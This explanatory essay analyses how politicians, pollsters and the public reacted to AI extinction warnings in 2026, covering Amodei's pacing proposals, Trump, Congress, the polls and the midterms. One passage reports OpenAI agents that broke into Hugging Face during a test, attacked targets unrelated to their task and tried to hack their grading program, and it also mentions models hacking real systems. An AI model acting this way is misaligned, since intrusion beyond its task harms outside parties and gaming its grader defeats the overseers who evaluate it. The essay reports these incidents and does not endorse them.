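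Hubinger's estimate was also more alarming than the similar numbers in earlier surveys. More than a third of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but the questions either covered the next hundred years or set no deadline. The median answer for the next hundred years was 5%, or about 0.5% per decade if the risk is constant. Hubinger's figure for a single decade is about twenty times higher. The researchers may have expected most of the danger to come early, which would narrow the gap, but their question also covered permanent disempowerment, while Hubinger wrote only about everyone dying.

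Some engineers objected to his giving a number at all. Bryan Cantrill called it irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear, and Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, agreed. Gold argued that journalists and other people without technical training hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a similar objection two years earlier, and it applies equally to an expert who puts the chance at one in a million. Omitting the number would not have prevented the alarm, since Coxon had frightened many people without giving one.

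### Amodei asks for a slower pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons, and neither is a probability of extinction.

Amodei cited two developments. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but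 he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That prediction is easier to check than Hubinger's. Its deadline is September 2027 at the latest, and it concerns what AI agents will be able to do, which evaluators can test without waiting for a disaster. The predicted event is also much smaller than extinction.

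Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

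He did not want to halt training. He thought the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time because nobody could have used the extra months well. He compared studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he considered the current models a "gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, so he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The argument depends on how much a delay would improve safety.

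Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the plan almost immediately. Altman also called the extinction risk "unacceptable", a word he had not used when senators asked him in 2023 about his worst fear. The companies had an interest in the outcome both times. Amodei argued that coordination would let them slow down without losing their commercial advantage, which would benefit the companies already in the lead. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government help. Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators is better evidence of sincerity, because the company accepted it before its rivals did.

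### Trump's answer

Trump responded four times in five days, and his language grew stronger. On 10 September he said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and his priority was keeping the United States ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Three days later, on a visit to Ireland, he blamed "very negative forces" for the worry (CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026)). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he also called the fears of extinction a "hoax".

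By calling the danger a "hoax", Trump went further than any earlier official. Earlier officials had mostly called it distant or thought it made no difference to current policy. Trump didn't explain why Hubinger's estimate was wrong, and he also claimed credit for controlling the danger. The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him writing that his administration had stopped AI companies from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and he named Amodei as an example. His government had indeed forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June because it feared their hacking abilities.

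The administration's actions that autumn were milder than his posts. It agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and it published a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators. Officials who expected only cyberattacks from AI could support both measures, so neither shows that the White House had come to believe the extinction warning.

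The reaction to the warnings was more sympathetic abroad. The European Union called for global rules that week, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, wanted a treaty on superintelligence, and the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety.

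### Congress and the problem of credibility

In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members of Congress who called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers to build in a "kill switch". Moran was more cautious after the warning and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

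Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" in a daytime talk show appearance. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up (BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026).

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, scheduled a vote on a bill about regulating data centres but gave no sign of planning anything broader. The House was due to meet for only four more days before the election. Many Democrats were already speaking of AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to be in charge.

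None of the lawmakers Solender quotes mentioned the 10% or said what they would do if it were 1%. At the official value of a life, a 10% chance that every American dies is an expected loss of about $480 trillion, roughly fifteen times the country's annual output. A legislator who accepted that figure would have wanted much more than a new committee. The lawmakers seem to have treated the estimate as a sign that informed people were frightened, and responded to that fear.

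Speaking anonymously to Solender, the most senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker said people who came with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their own credibility.

The remark describes a real difficulty for anyone who gives a high estimate. An extreme warning can change a listener's opinion of the danger, or of the person giving the warning. Suppose a legislator thinks that every speaker is either a sound expert or an alarmist. Alarmists always warn of extinction. Sound experts do so 90% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives these results for three legislators who hear the same warning:

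| Belief that the danger is real, before | Trust in the speaker, before | Belief that the danger is real, after | Trust in the speaker, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 90% | 6% | 34% |
| 30% | 50% | 44% | 23% |

The legislator in the top row ends up almost as calm as before and nearly certain that the speaker is an alarmist, much like the Democrat who spoke to Solender. More initial trust makes the warning more persuasive, which is one reason it could matter that Coxon had given up his shares. But all three legislators trust the speaker less after the warning, including the one whose fear rises most. The inputs are invented, and the calculation ignores that real legislators can ask a speaker for reasons.

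The same Democrat who disbelieved the prediction still thought Congress needed to understand AI better, and liked the idea of a select committee because it could "do that work for me".

### What the polls asked

| Pollster | Date of report, 2026 | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 16 September | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain that it could, 63% see at least a moderate risk |
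| CBS News | September | Pace of AI development | Americans want to slow it, not stop it |
| Quinnipiac University | 30 September | AI as a threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| AP-NORC | 8 October | Pace of AI development | 64% say it is too fast |

The Politico poll came out eight days after Coxon's posts and received the most dramatic coverage. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a judgement about risk as a fear. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went further. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was closer to the result. The 63% includes the 17% who were almost certain, and the other 46% chose something between that and a moderate risk. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified, and they can be almost certain that AI could destroy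 humanity but still think it probably won't.

Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned, but the increase from Politico's 63% is not evidence that fear was growing. People can be concerned without considering the risk moderate, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may call the risk small and still be concerned. The two polls could reflect the same opinions if everyone in Politico's 63% was also concerned and another 10% of the public was concerned but considered the risk small.

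Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52% chose people misusing AI, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Coxon and Hubinger had warned mainly about AI that nobody controls. Most of the public shared that concern when a pollster raised it, but ranked it below the more familiar danger of misuse, as AI researchers had done in the University College London survey.

Answers to policy questions were equally sensitive to wording. In the Politico poll, 48% supported a pause in AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it, were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. People who would accept a pause when it is the only restriction offered may choose a slowdown when they can. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports AP-NORC's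 finding that 64% held that view. They could include people who dislike AI's effects on schoolwork or electricity bills and never think about extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, the mildest measure, independent safety standards for AI companies, had the most support, at 86%.

The few comparisons over time don't support attributing all this worry to Coxon and Hubinger. In April 2023, 51% of Americans supported a pause in some AI research, slightly more than Politico's 48%, though the two questions differed. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives changed little between March and late September, despite the summer's hacking incidents and the extinction warnings. Because that question is about daily life, it could miss a new fear of a distant catastrophe, but the answers show no sign of a general turn against AI.

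The clearest change is partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the shares who were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023 and much less worried in 2026. Two readings are too few to tell how much of the gap opened before September. Some of the gap may come from liberals' distrust of a president who had embraced the AI industry.

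All of these were prompted questions, so they don't measure salience. Their headline results don't include probability estimates like Hubinger's, so they can't show whether the public's median estimate had changed from 15% in 2023, or whether hearing "10%" made any difference.

### The ban, the midterms and the next Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill the day after Coxon resigned. According to Fortune, he argued that even AI developers accept that the technology might endanger humanity's future. Later that month, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

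Reason's headline objection was that the ban would make today's AI illegal. The 2025 bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had the opposite defect, because it defined superintelligence so narrowly that it left out any safe one. People who think superintelligence would kill everybody need a ban that applies before it exists, so they have to name earlier warning signs, some of which current systems may already show. The proposed ban also went further than most voters seemed to want, if CBS was right that they preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

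By November, Casar and Amodei had moved closer together, and both wanted to restrict recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Casar, who wanted to ban superintelligence, described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei, who hoped to build superintelligence safely, used his second essay to propose legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a slower pace for the most advanced models, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

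Amodei also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argued that people can change the size of the risk by how carefully they train models, examine them and hold them back. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had similarly argued that any p(doom) includes a guess about how people will respond.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November by wide margins. AI was prominent in the campaign, mostly because of concerns about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills, which candidates of both parties blamed on data centres. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI seemed to have decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres, and voters opposed the centres in nearly all of them.

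Transformer also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly and groups that favoured safety rules had done well. These results are hard to interpret after a landslide, because any group that had backed mostly Democrats would look successful. Even so, legislators who had feared the industry's money had less reason to fear it afterwards.

Two weeks later Oz Amram published *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026), a tally of members of the incoming Congress who had made statements that took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. It counted 42 senators and 120 House members, or about 30% of Congress. In January *What Washington Says About AGI* had listed only 21 members, about 4%, who clearly took AGI seriously.

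Much of that difference could come from the method. Taking AGI seriously is different from taking catastrophe seriously, and members of Congress had ten more months to speak. Amram counted anyone who had earned an A or a B on his scale, so one strong statement in September would be enough, whatever the member did later. He had Anthropic's Claude grade every member, then checked the grades of nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. If Claude had wrongly given an A or a B to one in twenty of the House members who didn't deserve it, about 17 of the 120 would be mistakes, too few to explain a rise from 21 to 162.

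Turning statements into law would also be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, 18 more than Amram's 42. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take up to 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Amram, who wants Congress to act, thought Trump might change his mind if enough of the public demanded it. Amram gave one of his highest grades to Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats. Van Hollen had called in September for mandatory safeguards and a thorough testing regime.

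In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again asked for a pause and a ban. His bill had not become law.

### Why this warning got a different reaction

In March 2023 the White House press secretary laughed when a reporter quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought extinction was the most likely result of building superhuman AI. Hubinger's estimate was much lower, but politicians took it far more seriously, so a higher probability does not explain their response. Five other things had changed by September 2026, but because they were all present in the same week, nobody can isolate the effect of any one.

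Coxon and Hubinger worked for a company that was building the technology, and Coxon had given up shares in it. Mills notes that other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already secure. Coxon's insider status and the shares he gave up probably helped people believe him, but insiders had resigned in protest before. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left that company in 2024, and his posts drew about one twenty-eighth of the audience that Coxon's did, according to paddo. Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September, which implies around six million for Leike's. Views don't count distinct people, and the audience for posts about AI had probably grown since 2024, but if insider status were enough, Leike, the more senior of the two, should have had the larger effect.

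The ten-year horizon removed officials' most common excuse for setting superintelligence aside, which was that general AI seemed at least decades away. The White House had reasoned this way in 2016, and someone who accepts that reasoning ought to reconsider when an expert gives a date within the next few elections. Solender's report opens with the claim that AI could end humanity in the next decade, so the date had evidently reached Congress. Still, no experiment has varied the date while keeping the probability the same, and Geoffrey Hinton had already said in 2023 that runaway AI might no longer be decades away.

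By the time of Coxon's warning, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their models had hacked into real systems, and news reports on Coxon regularly mentioned this. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for changing his mind, which is direct evidence that the summer's incidents influenced one prominent person. The evidence that they influenced the public is weaker, because answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good stayed flat. Some of the political response also began before the warning. More than 1,300 AI workers had signed a letter in July asking the US government to slow the development of autonomous AI, members of Congress had introduced the kill-switch bill by August, and the British MP Alex Sobel introduced his ban on superintelligence on 8 September, hours before Coxon's first post.

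Visible advances seem to have mattered most to people inside the industry. Amodei's other reason was the speed of progress since the summer, and Christiano gave a similar reason. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" earlier the same week. Ordinary people had less chance to notice the advances, and their expectations of AI had hardly changed up to the spring in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys.

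Electoral advantage seems to explain only part of the demand for action. The election was eight weeks away, and Democrats, as the opposition party, could benefit from raising a danger that the president called a hoax. Most of the members who demanded action were Democrats, several of them blamed Republicans for the delay, and liberals accounted for the rise in YouGov's figures. But Luna and Cruz gained nothing by embarrassing Trump, and Sanders was still calling for a ban a month after the election.

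These causes may also have depended on one another. If Coxon had resigned in 2023, he would have had no hacked company to point to. And in the two months before his posts, the hacks alone had led to hearings and bills, but to much less alarm than followed the posts.
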